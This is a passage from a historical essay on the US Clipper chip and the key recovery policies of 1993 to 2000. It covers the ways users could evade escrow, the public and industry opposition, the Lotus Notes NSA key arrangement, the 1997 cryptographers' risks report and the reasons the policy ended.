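The police could still read such a message, because chip A's LEAF held the right session key. But they would have to ask the escrow agents for the unit key of chip A, whose owner might know nothing about the message, and that key would also decrypt all of the owner's other calls. A criminal could also use the trick to fake an alibi by making it look as though a chip had been in use somewhere else. Frankel and Yung imagined a gang running a premium-rate telephone line to collect LEAFs from its callers. This would have been harder on AT&T's device, because neither side chooses the session key. The gang could reuse a caller's key only if it had an accomplice and could get the key out of the device.

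Two accomplices could also hide what they said. They would compute a second key from their session key, have their chips make LEAFs for the second key, and encrypt the call with the session key. The police would find real serial numbers, get the real unit keys, recover the wrong session key and hear noise. The callers could say they had been testing their equipment. Because every LEAF was genuine, neither a longer checksum nor a limit on failed tries would have stopped this.

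### What a redesign could have fixed

| Way round the escrow | Who has to cheat | What the police get | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a LEAF that passes | The sender; on a phone call, both people | Nothing | A longer checksum or a limit on failed tries |
| Attach another person's LEAF | The sender, and usually an accomplice | The message, using an innocent person's unit key | Session keys that depend on the identity of both chips |
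| Make the LEAF for a different key | Both people | Noise | Chips that authenticate every message, its sender and its receiver |
| Encrypt first with something else | Both people | A message that is still encrypted | None |

Engineers knew how to make the repairs in the first three rows, though they would have required money, time or processing power, but nobody could have repaired the last. Suppose the two friends from the pencil-and-paper sum own Clipper phones. The caller works out 5792 on paper and reads it over the encrypted line. Both chips send genuine LEAFs, the escrow agents release the correct unit key, and the police decrypt the call and hear a voice say "5792". PGP could do the same job for email without the user doing any arithmetic. The chip encrypts whatever it receives and has no reliable way to tell a secret message from any other data. Frankel and Yung wrote of this kind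 of evasion, "There is nothing that can be done about that." The police would not know about the inner layer of encryption until they had obtained the unit key and removed the outer one.

Encrypting first requires both people to agree on a method beforehand. So Clipper could, at best, enforce escrow only when at least one person was not trying to evade it, as when a suspect wrote to a bank or a supplier. Denning and Smid therefore worried less about people who cheated together than about "rogue" products that could exchange messages with legitimate ones. Blaze's attack mattered because it made this possible for email.

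### Whether the paper killed Clipper

Some later accounts credit Blaze with ending the scheme. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, called his paper "the final death blow". The Register's report on a 2020 talk by Blaze, *Remember the Clipper chip?*, credited his discovery with "sealing its fate". But Blaze said in the talk that expensive, inconvenient hardware had helped doom the chip from the start.

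Most of the opposition to Clipper came before Blaze's paper. Kehl and colleagues record that only two of the 320 comments NIST received on the proposal in 1993 were favourable, and that 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip in a poll of March 1994, a month before Blaze wrote his draft. The government had adopted the standard that February despite the comments. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the administration was backing away from Clipper by July 1994, when Vice President Gore wrote a letter about it. The letter came seven weeks after Markoff's story, so Blaze's paper may well have hurried the retreat.

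It is much harder to believe that the retreat from Clipper depended on the flaw. EFF considers the proposal dead only by 1996, and blames public opposition as well as the flaw. Later key recovery plans also failed, though they did not rely on Clipper's checksum. Jarvis and Martin interviewed people involved in the policy and weighed four possible causes of its failure, none of which was Blaze's discovery.

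Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end, but that key escrow would probably have failed even with a sounder mechanism. A growing store of users' keys would have been an attractive target for thieves. The scheme also required a special chip just as it was becoming possible for manufacturers to add encryption in software for almost nothing.

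## Why manufacturers and buyers refused the chip

### Comments, a poll and a petition

Opponents organised within weeks of the announcement. In June 1993 a board Congress had created to advise on computer security held several days of hearings and passed two resolutions criticising the chip, according to a summary by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigned against the chip. At the end of July NIST published the proposed standard and invited comments.

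NIST received 320 comments, 22 from government bodies, 22 from industry and 276 from individuals. It acknowledged that nearly all the industry and individual comments opposed the standard, but did not say how many comments were favourable. If Kehl and colleagues are right that there were only two, at most two of the 22 government bodies endorsed the chip. The comments show what worried the people who wrote in, but they are not a measure of public opinion, because EFF collected 225 of them by email and forwarded them, and most of those repeated EFF's own points.

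| Concern | Industry organisations (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| The government had not explained how escrow would work | 19 | 213 |
| The standard might lead to a ban on other encryption | 5 | 200 |
| Escrow might infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 |
| The cipher was secret | 15 | 193 |
| American companies would lose sales abroad | 8 | 28 |
| Criminals would not use it | 1 | 20 |
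| Software would be cheaper and more useful than a chip | 4 | 7 |

The complaint in the top row was about the consultation. In its notice, NIST asked people to judge a key escrow system without telling them who would hold the keys or how the police would get them, and a member of its advisory board called the notice "content-free". NIST replied that those matters belonged to the Attorney General and lay outside a technical standard. Reno named the escrow agents on 4 February 1994, the date on NIST's approval, so nobody could comment on the choice before NIST approved the standard.

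A few weeks later, Yankelovich Partners polled 1,000 Americans for Time and CNN. According to Time (1994), two-thirds thought it more important to protect the privacy of phone calls than to preserve police wiretaps, and 80 per cent opposed the Clipper chip once they had been told about it. Many of them had probably never heard of the chip before the interview, so the interviewers' description may have influenced the second answer.

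After cryptographers and other experts wrote a letter of protest in January 1994, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) ran an electronic petition against the chip. People signed by emailing the words "I oppose Clipper". CPSR (1994) counted more than 10,000 signatures in two weeks, more than the estimated number of chips the government had on order. The total eventually passed 50,000.

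### What AT&T sold

People could sign the petition with one email, but a Clipper telephone device cost more than $1,000. Blaze recalls that AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product with the chip. The chips were not ready when the White House announced them in April 1993. In August, while waiting for them, AT&T introduced a version of the device that used its own ciphers and had no escrow.

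Stephen Walker, a former NSA and Defense Department official who ran a computer-security company, told a Senate subcommittee in May 1994 that events had come "full circle", since AT&T was again selling the kind of product that had alarmed the government in 1992 (Walker, 1994).

By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 devices, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study ordered by Congress. Of the four models, one contained only the Clipper chip and sold mainly to government agencies, two contained only AT&T's ciphers, and one contained both. The study doesn't break down sales by model, but Clipper sales must have been lower than the total. The FBI had planned for the government to buy 9,000 Clipper devices. If it did, all other customers together bought at most 6,000 devices of any kind.

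Gizmodo's thirtieth-anniversary article on the chip described the government as the only customer, a slightly stronger claim than the Council's "primarily". AT&T did not conceal the chip, but its product literature did not feature it, and customers had to know enough to ask. Walker had heard an estimate that the company would sell at least as many devices as there were secure telephones for classified calls, about 250,000. Total sales by early 1996 were at most 6 per cent of that.

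### Whether criminals would use it

Few of the comments to NIST mentioned criminals, but the objection that criminals would avoid the chip challenged the scheme's purpose. Dorothy Denning and Stewart Baker replied that criminals, like everyone else, mostly use what shops sell. Baker added that the government had no need to help spread unbreakable encryption, regardless of what criminals did. On this view, Clipper could succeed without the police ever decrypting a call if it kept other encrypted telephones from becoming common.

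Decades later, Baker gave Jarvis and Martin a similar account of the NSA's thinking. The agency assumed criminals and terrorists would be able to write their own encryption programs. It would have settled for a guarantee that no company making more than $10 million a year would write one, because it expected smaller companies to make mistakes it could exploit.

The National Research Council accepted part of this defence. It thought criminals with simple needs might well use Clipper phones if they were widely available, and might even talk more freely because they felt safe. More careful criminals would choose something else, but the police might still learn something when they called people outside their circle on ordinary phones. Senior officials had conceded that they could not stop careful criminals, and had aimed the policy at careless ones.

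Walker doubted that many careless criminals would own the device. People who did not expect a wiretap would not buy a secure phone, and people who did would buy a model without escrow. Some officials argued that the scheme would be worthwhile if it exposed a single plot like the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. Walker pointed out that those bombers had gone back for the deposit on the truck they blew up, and that people like that would not think to buy a secure phone. Clipper could therefore catch only someone worried enough to encrypt calls but too careless to find out who held the key. There would have been many such people if encryption had come built into every telephone, but customers had to choose to buy the $1,000 attachment.

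Walker also estimated how often the police would tap a Clipper phone. The United States had about 500 million telephones, and Walker expected about 1,000 wiretap orders a year, each covering up to five phones, for a total of up to 5,000. If AT&T sold 250,000 Clipper devices, 0.05 per cent of phones would have one, or about 2.5 of the 5,000 tapped each year. Walker assumed that the two escrow centres would cost $6 million a year to run. NIST's own estimate was $16 million, which would raise the cost of each Clipper tap.

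| Clipper devices in use | Share of US phones | Tapped phones with one, per year | Escrow cost per tap at $6 million a year | Escrow cost per tap at $16 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 0.05% | 2.5 | $2.4 million | $6.4 million |
| 2.5 million | 0.5% | 25 | $240,000 | $640,000 |
| 25 million | 5% | 250 | $24,000 | $64,000 |

An ordinary wiretap cost $50,000 to $60,000, so Walker thought that only the bottom row made any financial sense. Even in that row, the price of a device would have to fall a long way, and at $100 each consumers would spend $2.5 billion. The calculation also overstates Clipper's benefit. It assumes that criminals are as likely as other people to own the device, and it counts every tapped phone that has one, although the device encrypts a call only if the person at the other end has one too.

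Officials hoped to lower the price by buying devices in bulk, but Walker thought 9,000 devices were far too few to do that. He also warned that if the police rarely asked for keys, the people guarding them would grow careless, exposing the customers who had trusted the system.

### The secret cipher

Fifteen industry organisations objected that nobody outside the government could evaluate Skipjack, the chip's cipher. Some commenters suspected that there was a second way in besides the escrowed keys. NIST replied that the cipher had no trap doors or known weaknesses and that the government used it for its own communications. Clipper devices were approved to carry classified information up to the "secret" level. Even Walker, who opposed the scheme, was convinced that Skipjack was very good.

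Critics also objected to the NSA's role in designing the cipher. EPIC pointed out that Congress had passed the Computer Security Act in 1987 to limit the NSA's part in writing civilian standards, yet the agency had taken a leading part in this one. Customers who wanted protection from eavesdroppers had to take the word of an agency whose main work was eavesdropping. Five reviewers with security clearances could vouch for the mathematics, but foreign companies had no reason to rely on them.

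### The store of keys

Anyone who stole the escrowed keys could decrypt Clipper calls without breaking the cipher. On the MacNeil/Lehrer television programme, Lynn McNulty of NIST promised that there would be "no vulnerability there that can be exploited" by a rogue police agency or a hostile outsider. The National Research Council, however, warned that any outside holder of keys gives thieves and blackmailers another target, though splitting the keys makes theft harder. It thought that risks that depend on people following procedures tend to become real problems over the long run, and that only experience would show how serious these were.

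Much of the distrust concerned the escrow agents. Both ultimately answered to the president, and the Council recalled that the White House had in the past tried to use the tax service against its political enemies. The Treasury, which held half of each key, also had the power to conduct some wiretaps. The government could claim immunity from lawsuits if an agent released a key improperly.

Defenders of the chip replied that voters can remove a government that abuses its power but not a private company. The record of each key request would also have discouraged a rogue investigator, though AT&T's other models kept that investigator out without any agency's help.

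Walker believed the officials were honest and could protect the keys under normal circumstances, but he wanted Congress to debate the scheme and the courts to hold the keys. Congress had legalised wiretaps that way in 1968, and Walker expected most Americans to accept key escrow on the same terms. The Time/CNN poll, in which two-thirds of respondents ranked phone privacy above wiretaps, casts some doubt on that expectation.

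### A chip when software was nearly free

Because the cipher had to stay secret, every product needed a tamper-resistant chip. At the Senate hearing, Walker's side demonstrated a program called Talker that turned two ordinary Apple laptops into telephones, using their built-in microphones and speakers. Walker testified that adding DES to such a program would be trivial. A laptop owner could then make encrypted calls for the price of the software.

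NIST argued that software is easy to change, so a user could strip the escrow out of it. In August 1993 it had asked software companies to help find a secure solution. This was a real problem for the government, but the chip shifted the burden of solving it to manufacturers and customers. A hardware company had to design its product around a part from the only supplier the government had approved so far, though NIST said that others could qualify. Companies that sold email programs or word processors on floppy disks could not include a chip, so their customers would have had to buy a separate card, such as Tessera, to use the encryption.

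### Foreign buyers and foreign products

The industry worried that nobody abroad would buy a telephone or computer if two American agencies held its keys. NIST replied that companies were still free to make other products and that the government already allowed exports of key escrow equipment. But permission to export the equipment did not give foreign banks or ministries a reason to buy it.

The Software Publishers Association, a trade group, tried to show how easily such buyers could go elsewhere. Its June 1993 survey counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones, although officials had maintained that no comparable foreign products were on sale. Jarvis and Martin note that at least 48 of the foreign products used DES. American companies could rarely export DES, so the association argued that the controls were giving foreign competitors the market.

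By May 1994 the survey had grown to 340 foreign products from 22 countries, 155 of them with DES, and 423 American products, 245 of them with DES. The larger count put the United States ahead, so the claim that it had fallen behind did not hold up for long, but DES was still easy to buy abroad. Walker's company ordered DES products from several countries, including Germany, Israel and Britain, and they arrived within days. Its staff examined some of them and found shortcuts, such as keys made from words the user typed, that would have failed a review for national security use. American commercial products had the same shortcuts.

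These figures count products and don't measure how many people bought them. The survey also covered programs and equipment for encrypting text, files and data, which competed with Capstone and Tessera, the versions of the chip meant for computers, so few of the products could have replaced a Clipper telephone.

Walker could cite sales that American companies had lost, but export controls on DES had caused those losses. One small company, Semaphore, wanted to bid with AT&T to secure the network of Hong Kong's immigration department, but learned in April 1993 that it would not get a licence. Its competitors all offered equipment from Racal, a British company with no such restriction. The case showed that foreign customers would buy elsewhere when they had to, but not how they would respond to escrow. Baker later complained that nobody had looked closely at industry's claim. A company selling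 in Turkey, for example, could have stored the keys there under Turkish court orders. But governments would have had to negotiate such arrangements, and in 1994 Walker knew of little progress. The National Research Council called the lack of a coherent international plan "a major failing".

### PGP

Of the substitutes for the chip, Phil Zimmermann's free program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), alarmed officials most in principle, but it was also the hardest for ordinary people to use. PGP gives each user a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that person, and a secret key to decrypt it. For each message, the program makes a new session key, encrypts the text with it, encrypts the session key with the recipient's public key, and sends both together. Only the recipient can decrypt that copy of the session key, whereas the government could decrypt the one in a LEAF.

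Users of the program had to generate their own keys, obtain other people's and check that each one belonged to the person named on it. Denning told Jarvis and Martin that this was "way, way too hard for the average person to use". Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of EFF who opposed Clipper, agreed that it took a technical expert. Denning thought the program had no effect on the policy. Bruce McConnell, who helped lead the Clinton administration's committee on encryption, remembered it as "background noise" beside commercial products. For most people in 1994, the practical alternative to a Clipper phone was an ordinary phone with no encryption, and they were content with it.

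Customs opened its investigation of Zimmermann two months before the White House announced Clipper. Jarvis and Martin think officials may have encouraged it to remove an obstacle to the chip, but they found no evidence of who started it. In May 1994 Zimmermann still faced a possible four years in prison. Walker told the senators that NIST had recently put a federal standard containing the program code for DES on the internet. Computers in Denmark, Britain and Taiwan copied it at once. NIST then moved the file and added a warning that exporting it was illegal, and the foreign copies soon carried the same warning. Walker said Zimmermann was accused of nothing more than what NIST had done.

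### What compulsion would have required

The voluntary scheme depended on private customers preferring the chip, but they gained little by choosing it. Its commercial advantage was that it combined a strong cipher with easy export, and one of AT&T's models without escrow could also be exported. Administration officials told the National Research Council that they hoped the chip would become the standard in practice. If it had, it might have driven other secure telephones off the market, and the Council doubted that customers would then have had a real choice.

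Without a new law, an agency that used Clipper phones could require its contractors to buy them, much as the Defense Department already did with secure telephones. It was less clear whether an agency could require the same of members of the public who dealt with it. Lawyers at the Congressional Research Service concluded in October 1994 that requiring the chip beyond federal computer systems would take legislation. The administration had examined the constitutional problems and decided not to make the chip mandatory for private persons, according to *Encryption policy for the global information infrastructure*. In May 1994 Raymond Kammer, NIST's deputy director, repeated that the government sought no law to restrict domestic encryption (NIST 1994).

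In August 1995, EPIC (1995) released files it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They showed that the FBI had advised in 1993 that the scheme would need a law covering every encryption product. So the chip's strongest supporters in government agreed with its critics that a voluntary version would fail. The files do not prove that Kammer was lying, because the White House had never adopted the bureau's proposal, but they gave the 200 individuals who had asked NIST for a guarantee against a ban better grounds for their suspicion. No administration could have given a binding guarantee, since Congress can change the law at any time. The National Research Council also noted that a popular voluntary system would have made a later ban easier to carry out.

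A law of the kind the FBI described would have affected much more than telephones. Going by Walker's survey, manufacturers would have had to redesign or withdraw 423 American products, and customs officers would have had to keep out 340 foreign ones, some of which buyers could download or carry in on a floppy disk. The government would also have had to stop Americans from using PGP, a program it had failed to keep inside the country.

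## Key recovery, 1995 to 2000, and the end of the policy

By 1995 AT&T had sold few Clipper telephones, and encryption was moving into software, which could not contain a tamper-resistant chip. The administration still wanted police to be able to decrypt communications with legal authority, but it stopped relying on the chip. In August 1995 officials proposed letting companies export software with keys of up to 64 bits if approved agents held the keys. On 12 July 1996 Vice President Gore announced a broader plan, and officials began to call the arrangement key recovery.

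Under this plan, "trusted private sector parties" would hold spare keys and release them to owners who had lost their own, or to police with proper authority, according to IEEE (1996), a news summary from the engineers' professional society. The plan addressed several of the objections to the chip. It needed no secret cipher or special hardware, and customers did not have to leave their keys with two agencies of the executive branch. It also gave customers a way to recover their encrypted files if they lost the key. Bruce McConnell, who helped lead the administration's encryption committee, told Jarvis and Martin that officials marketed it "as the thing that everybody will want". But the police could still get a key without its owner finding out, and Gore won little support from the computer industry or from privacy groups.

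### The export offer of October 1996

Officials again used the export licence to try to get key recovery into products without a new law. On 1 October 1996 the White House announced that for up to two years companies could export products with 56-bit keys, the length DES used. In return, each company had to commit to building and selling products with key recovery.

A company would submit a detailed plan for developing products with key recovery, and the government would review its current product once and license it for six months. The company could renew the licence only by meeting the milestones in its plan. The short licences followed a request from Gore. *Modifications to Encryption Proposal* (Deutch, 1996), a memorandum from the director of the CIA, records that Gore had asked for tighter control of products without key recovery, to limit the damage to law enforcement.

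| Product | During the two-year offer | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | Exportable | Exportable |
| 56-bit keys, no key recovery | Exportable on six-month licences, if the company kept to its plan | Not exportable |
| Key recovery, any key length | Exportable | Exportable |

The key holder could be a department of the customer's own company, and Americans could keep using any encryption they liked within the United States. The administration also promised to seek a law that would punish the improper release of keys and protect key holders who released them properly.

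That November President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. Export law had provisions for lifting controls on goods that foreigners could already buy elsewhere. Clinton (1996), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, told Congress that these provisions would not apply to encryption, although the commerce secretary could still consider foreign competition in particular cases. This weakened one of the industry's arguments, which the Software Publishers Association had been supporting since 1993 by counting foreign encryption products.

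In the first seven months of the offer, the Commerce Department received more than 1,000 licence applications, for exports worth over $500 million, and 33 companies filed plans. Officials presented these numbers as proof that the policy was working, but the numbers are better evidence that companies wanted to export DES, which the offer let them do immediately, while key recovery was still only a promise. EFF's machine broke DES in 1998, before the two years were up.

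### An alliance with mixed motives

On 2 October 1996, eleven companies announced an alliance to develop key recovery. Business Wire's *High-Tech Leaders Join Forces to Enable International Strong Encryption* (1996) listed Apple, IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Sun Microsystems, the parcel company UPS and RSA Data Security, a leading encryption firm, among the members. Another member was Trusted Information Systems, Stephen Walker's company. Walker had testified against the Clipper chip in 1994 and now sold key recovery products. By December the alliance had gained 29 more members, according to *KRA_gak* (1996), a notice posted to a mailing list. It later grew to more than 50.

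The members and the government meant somewhat different things by key recovery. The members' announcement described a way to recover lost keys "without the need to store or 'escrow' them with a third party", and added that it could also meet the needs of police with a court order. An IBM manager spoke of businesses controlling the recovery of their own keys. The alliance's charter also called for key recovery products to work with products that lacked key recovery, which would have let criminals avoid it easily.

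Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, spoke in favor of key recovery and against the government's plan within a day. Armour (1996), in *Key recovery/RSA/Bidzos/WTF?!?*, compared the two statements and asked whether one was a mistake. In the alliance's announcement, Bidzos said that "in an imperfect world" the technique would let customers use whatever governments allowed. In the *New York Times*, he called the government's plan "disastrous". The statements are compatible if Bidzos wanted the exports but disliked the condition attached to them. In September 1997, he wrote in the same newspaper that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives.

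Bidzos later told Jarvis and Martin that some members "wanted to genuinely help" and that others simply hadn't wanted to turn down the government. The alliance disbanded in 1999, according to Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems*.

### Lotus Notes: 40 bits for the NSA, 64 for everyone else

Lotus, an IBM subsidiary, had already sold foreigners a product that gave the US government an advantage in reading their messages. The product was Notes, a program for email and shared documents. Export rules limited its International Edition to 40-bit keys, and customers no longer trusted keys that short. In January 1996 Lotus announced a deal with the NSA that let it use 64-bit keys abroad. Ray Ozzie, who led the development of Notes, said that the company had been "desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution", as quoted in IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption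 Key to U.S. Government* (1996).

Kaufman (1996), a Notes developer, posted the company's technical account. For each message, the program picked a random 64-bit session key, encrypted 24 of its bits with a public key the government had supplied, and attached the result to the message. Only the holder of the matching private key could recover the 24 bits.

Anyone else who intercepted the message had to search all 64 bits, or 2^64 keys (about 18 billion billion). The NSA could decrypt its 24 bits and search the other 40, or 2^40 keys (about 1.1 trillion). The NSA's search was smaller by a factor of 2^24, or 16.8 million. The table shows how long EFF's 1998 machine would have taken to try every key if it could have tested Notes keys as fast as DES keys.

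| Product | The NSA's search | Anyone else's search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 40-bit export | 2^40 keys, 12 seconds | 2^40 keys, 12 seconds |
| Notes, International Edition | 2^40 keys, 12 seconds | 2^64 keys, 6.5 years |
| Notes, North American Edition | 2^64 keys, 6.5 years | 2^64 keys, 6.5 years |

For a foreign customer, then, the deal was better than the legal alternative. The NSA could read no more than before, and a rival company or a thief faced a much longer search. But a foreign government could have spent $25 million on a hundred such machines and tried all 2^64 keys in 24 days.

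Users could try to strip out the attached block, as they could with Clipper's LEAF, so the receiving copy of Lotus Notes would decrypt a message only if the block was present and correct. It could not decrypt the block, but it had the session key and the government's public key, so it could rebuild the block and compare the two. This check was stricter than Clipper's 16-bit checksum, and random guessing would not have beaten it. But Notes was software, and Kaufman acknowledged that people could remove the check by altering the program at both ends.

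The program also had to mix random padding into the block with the 24 bits, and send the padding to the recipient in encrypted form. Without the padding, an eavesdropper could have used the public key as the receiving copy did, encrypting each of the 16.8 million possible values until one matched the block. Finding the whole key would then have taken 2^24 + 2^40 trials instead of 2^24 × 2^40, almost as few as the NSA needed.

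Under Clipper, the police had to certify a wiretap before they could get a key. Under the Notes scheme, the holder of the private key needed no one's permission to decrypt the 24 key bits of any message it had intercepted.

Many foreign customers learned of this from the press. On 18 November 1997 the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that Notes had 400,000 to 500,000 users in Sweden, including all 349 members of parliament, 15,000 tax officials and staff of the defence department. Metzger (1997) passed on a translation in *The Key Escrow Shoe Drops in Sweden*. The defence department's data security chief had not known about the arrangement. Parliament's director said that Sweden should not leave the keys to sensitive information "to the U.S. government or anyone else". The roughly 60 companies that answered a Swedish business federation's survey absolutely did not want their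 keys deposited in the United States. Lotus could not tell the newspaper which authorities held the government's key or what rules they followed.

The newspaper got some of this wrong, because nobody had deposited any customer's key. Kaufman (1999) complained that the scheme had never been secret, because Lotus had announced it in a press release, and that people kept finding the release and presenting it as a revelation. The complaint is fair, but customers who had missed one press release still felt deceived. Sweden is the best test of the industry's claim that foreigners would reject products the US government could read, and the result is mixed. Hundreds of thousands of people there used Notes without knowing about the arrangement. Officials and companies objected strongly once they learned of it, but the newspaper did not report that anyone had stopped using Notes.

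### The argument of the 1997 risks report

Many cryptographers doubted that anyone could build key recovery safely on the scale the government wanted. Eleven of them explained why in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). The eleven, who included Blaze, Bellovin, Diffie and Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA public-key method, left civil liberties aside and looked only at engineering and cost. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group with industry funding, coordinated the work. A second edition, published in 1998, included replies to critics.

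Abelson and colleagues began with what governments were asking for. The police wanted to recover keys without the user's knowledge, at any hour and within two hours of a request, for telephone calls and other communications as well as stored files. They also wanted nearly all encryption to include key recovery, because it would be of little use if suspects could easily pick a product without it.

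Ordinary users need far less from key recovery than the government does. A company may want a spare key to the files of an employee who has left. Nobody needs a spare key to a telephone call, because if the session key fails the two devices can agree on a new one. A company can keep its spare keys in a bank's safe deposit box, and the few people who handle them usually know one another, so a stranger's request would stand out. The company also has no reason to hide the recovery from the employee. Customers would therefore not pay for the government's version voluntarily, since most would get nothing from its extra features.

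The authors then argued that any system built to the government's requirements creates a second way to read a message that the user cannot see or control. Someone has to spend years guarding a secret that unlocks other people's data, and, as critics of Clipper had already warned, a store of keys attracts thieves and dishonest insiders. Key recovery also removes a protection called forward secrecy. Many systems destroy a call's key as soon as the call ends, so that a later theft cannot expose what the callers said. With key recovery, the key or the means to rebuild it has to be kept in case the police ask for it.

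Abelson and colleagues expected that by 2000 a worldwide key recovery system could involve thousands of products, thousands of key holders and hundreds of billions of session keys. The United States alone had more than 17,000 police agencies that might request keys. If there were 100 billion keys and American courts approved as many wiretaps as in 1994, key holders would guard about 87 million keys for every wiretap, though police would also want keys for computers they had seized.

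For each request, a key holder would have two hours to check that the officer and the court order were genuine, that the order covered the right person and that it had not expired. The holder would then have to recover the key and send it securely. Officers in distant places would have to prove their identity electronically, using keys of their own. Anyone who stole an officer's signing key could use it to request other people's keys.

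Nobody had run a secure system of that size. Researchers had found weaknesses in most key recovery designs after their release, including Clipper, which was designed by what may have been the most expert cryptographic agency in the world. Extra safeguards could reduce the risk but would add expense. Splitting each key between two holders, for example, would at least double the cost of holding it. Abelson and colleagues concluded that a worldwide system would bring "substantial sacrifices in security" and might cost many billions of dollars. In Nextgov's *Experts pan administration's key-recovery infrastructure* (1997), Blaze said that cryptographers knew how to do encryption "essentially for free" and that key recovery would make it expensive.

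Some critics objected that the authors had assumed a single central system. The authors answered that the risks came from what the police required, however many companies held the keys. Critics also pointed out that members of the alliance were already building products. The authors answered that many of these served narrow uses, such as a company's own files, and that none met the demands of both governments and users.

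Other critics said that the benefits outweighed the costs, a judgment the paper left to policymakers and the market. Its case is strong but limited. It shows that encryption with the government's key recovery would be riskier and more expensive than encryption without it, but it doesn't estimate how often keys would leak or the value of the wiretaps that key recovery would save. Jarvis and Martin note that officials may have been willing to accept some weakness in exchange for access. Jim Dempsey, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, thought the paper had at least stopped officials from saying "we know what we're doing. Trust us."

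### The National Research Council, the OECD and Europe

Congress had asked the National Research Council for independent advice, and the council's committee published its findings in May 1996. They were closer to the industry's position than to the administration's. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members held security clearances, and those members concluded that people could debate the policy properly without classified information. That made it harder for officials to answer critics by citing secret information.

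The committee accepted that wiretaps were valuable and that encryption would frustrate some of them. It still judged that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and that this spread was inevitable in the long run. It found that export controls could slow the sale of encryption products but could not stop knowledge of encryption from spreading. It recommended that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States, that policy should follow market forces more closely, and that the government should gradually relax export controls without abolishing them.

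The White House called its October offer "broadly consistent" with this advice. Letting companies export DES was consistent with it, but making the permission temporary and conditional on products that few customers had asked for was hard to reconcile with following the market.

The administration also needed other governments to cooperate, because a key held in one country would be of little use to police in another without an agreement. It asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 29 mostly rich countries, to endorse key recovery. France supported it, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it on civil liberties grounds.

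The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy*, which members adopted on 27 March 1997, provides that national policies "may allow lawful access" to keys or decrypted text. It adds that this does not imply that governments should, or should not, pass laws to provide such access. Marc Rotenberg, who ran the Electronic Privacy Information Center, later said that the OECD had explicitly rejected the American proposal. The text does not explicitly reject it, but it does not give the endorsement that Washington had wanted.

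In October 1997 the European Commission warned more bluntly that people who feared monitoring through key access might prefer to stay in "the anonymous off-line world". Britain's position is less clear. Jarvis and Martin write that the Labour government elected in 1997 drew back from its predecessor's support for the American plan. But in mid-1998 Abelson and colleagues reported British moves to license companies that vouch for people's keys online only if those companies used key recovery software.

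### Why the policy ended

Jarvis and Martin date the end of the policy to late 1997, when, as McConnell recalled, the general feeling in government was that it was already too late for the policy to work. They asked 55 people involved in the dispute for interviews, and 11 agreed. McConnell called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Dorothy Denning, Clipper's best-known academic defender, thought industry had played perhaps the largest part. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, did not think there was a single cause, but recalled that everybody understood the policy could not work if companies did not want it to.

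The companies repeated their argument against the chip, that government access would drive foreign customers to other suppliers, and added that Washington would then know less about what people were using. Microsoft had the money to press the point through trade associations. In 1998 a presidential advisory committee backed part of the argument, finding that a lack of encryption was a "deal breaker" for many business customers and that American companies were pairing their software with foreign-made encryption. Denning added that the FBI "was not having all that much trouble" with encryption, which weakened the case for accepting such losses.

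The researchers Pednekar-Magal and Shields had argued in 2003 that the White House gave way because Congress would otherwise have forced it to by passing the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act. Congress never passed that bill or any of its rivals. The people interviewed gave Congress little weight, and Dempsey remembered a large middle group of members who were not deeply engaged. The two accounts overlap because the companies did much of their lobbying in Congress, so an administration that expected to lose a vote there would also have been reacting to industry.

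Richard George, a technical director at the NSA, disagreed with most of the others. George did not see industry as a big influence and thought that the courts had brought the policy "to its knees", along with a public that was up in arms about privacy. Three lawsuits had attacked the export rules as limits on free speech:

- Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that program code is speech, and later found the export rules unconstitutional.
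- Phil Karn wanted to export a disk containing code from a book that was already on sale abroad. A judge in Washington dismissed the case in 1996.
- Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to teach an encryption program to classes that included foreign students. The case was still unresolved in late 1997.

One win and one loss in lower courts were not enough to end a national policy, and McConnell said that the briefings sent to senior officials never mentioned the cases as relevant to key escrow. Jarvis and Martin also question whether George, who worked on protecting the government's own communications, was in a good position to see the lobbying. George's account may better fit the later loosening of export controls, since an appeals court upheld Bernstein's victory in May 1999, eight months before the government rewrote the rules.

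Stewart Baker, the NSA's former chief lawyer, combined the two explanations. He doubted that privacy groups and academics could have won alone, but said that "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins". This seems the most plausible account, with industry having the greater influence. But it rests on a few people's memories more than 20 years after the events, and none of the 11 interviewees had spent their main career at the FBI, the policy's most determined supporter. The interviews also explain why officials lost confidence in 1997 better than they explain why the rules took until 2000 to change.

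### After the policy

In September 1998, as the two-year offer was running out, the administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. The January 2000 rules let companies export consumer encryption of any key length to most of the world after a single review, without the key recovery that officials had wanted in exchange for allowing exports of strong encryption.

The NSA kept seeking access to encrypted communications. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described Bullrun, an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence international standards. Jarvis and Martin think the agency may have invested more in covert methods because it had lost the public argument. If so, foreign buyers who had refused products with openly announced government access may have bought products with hidden weaknesses.

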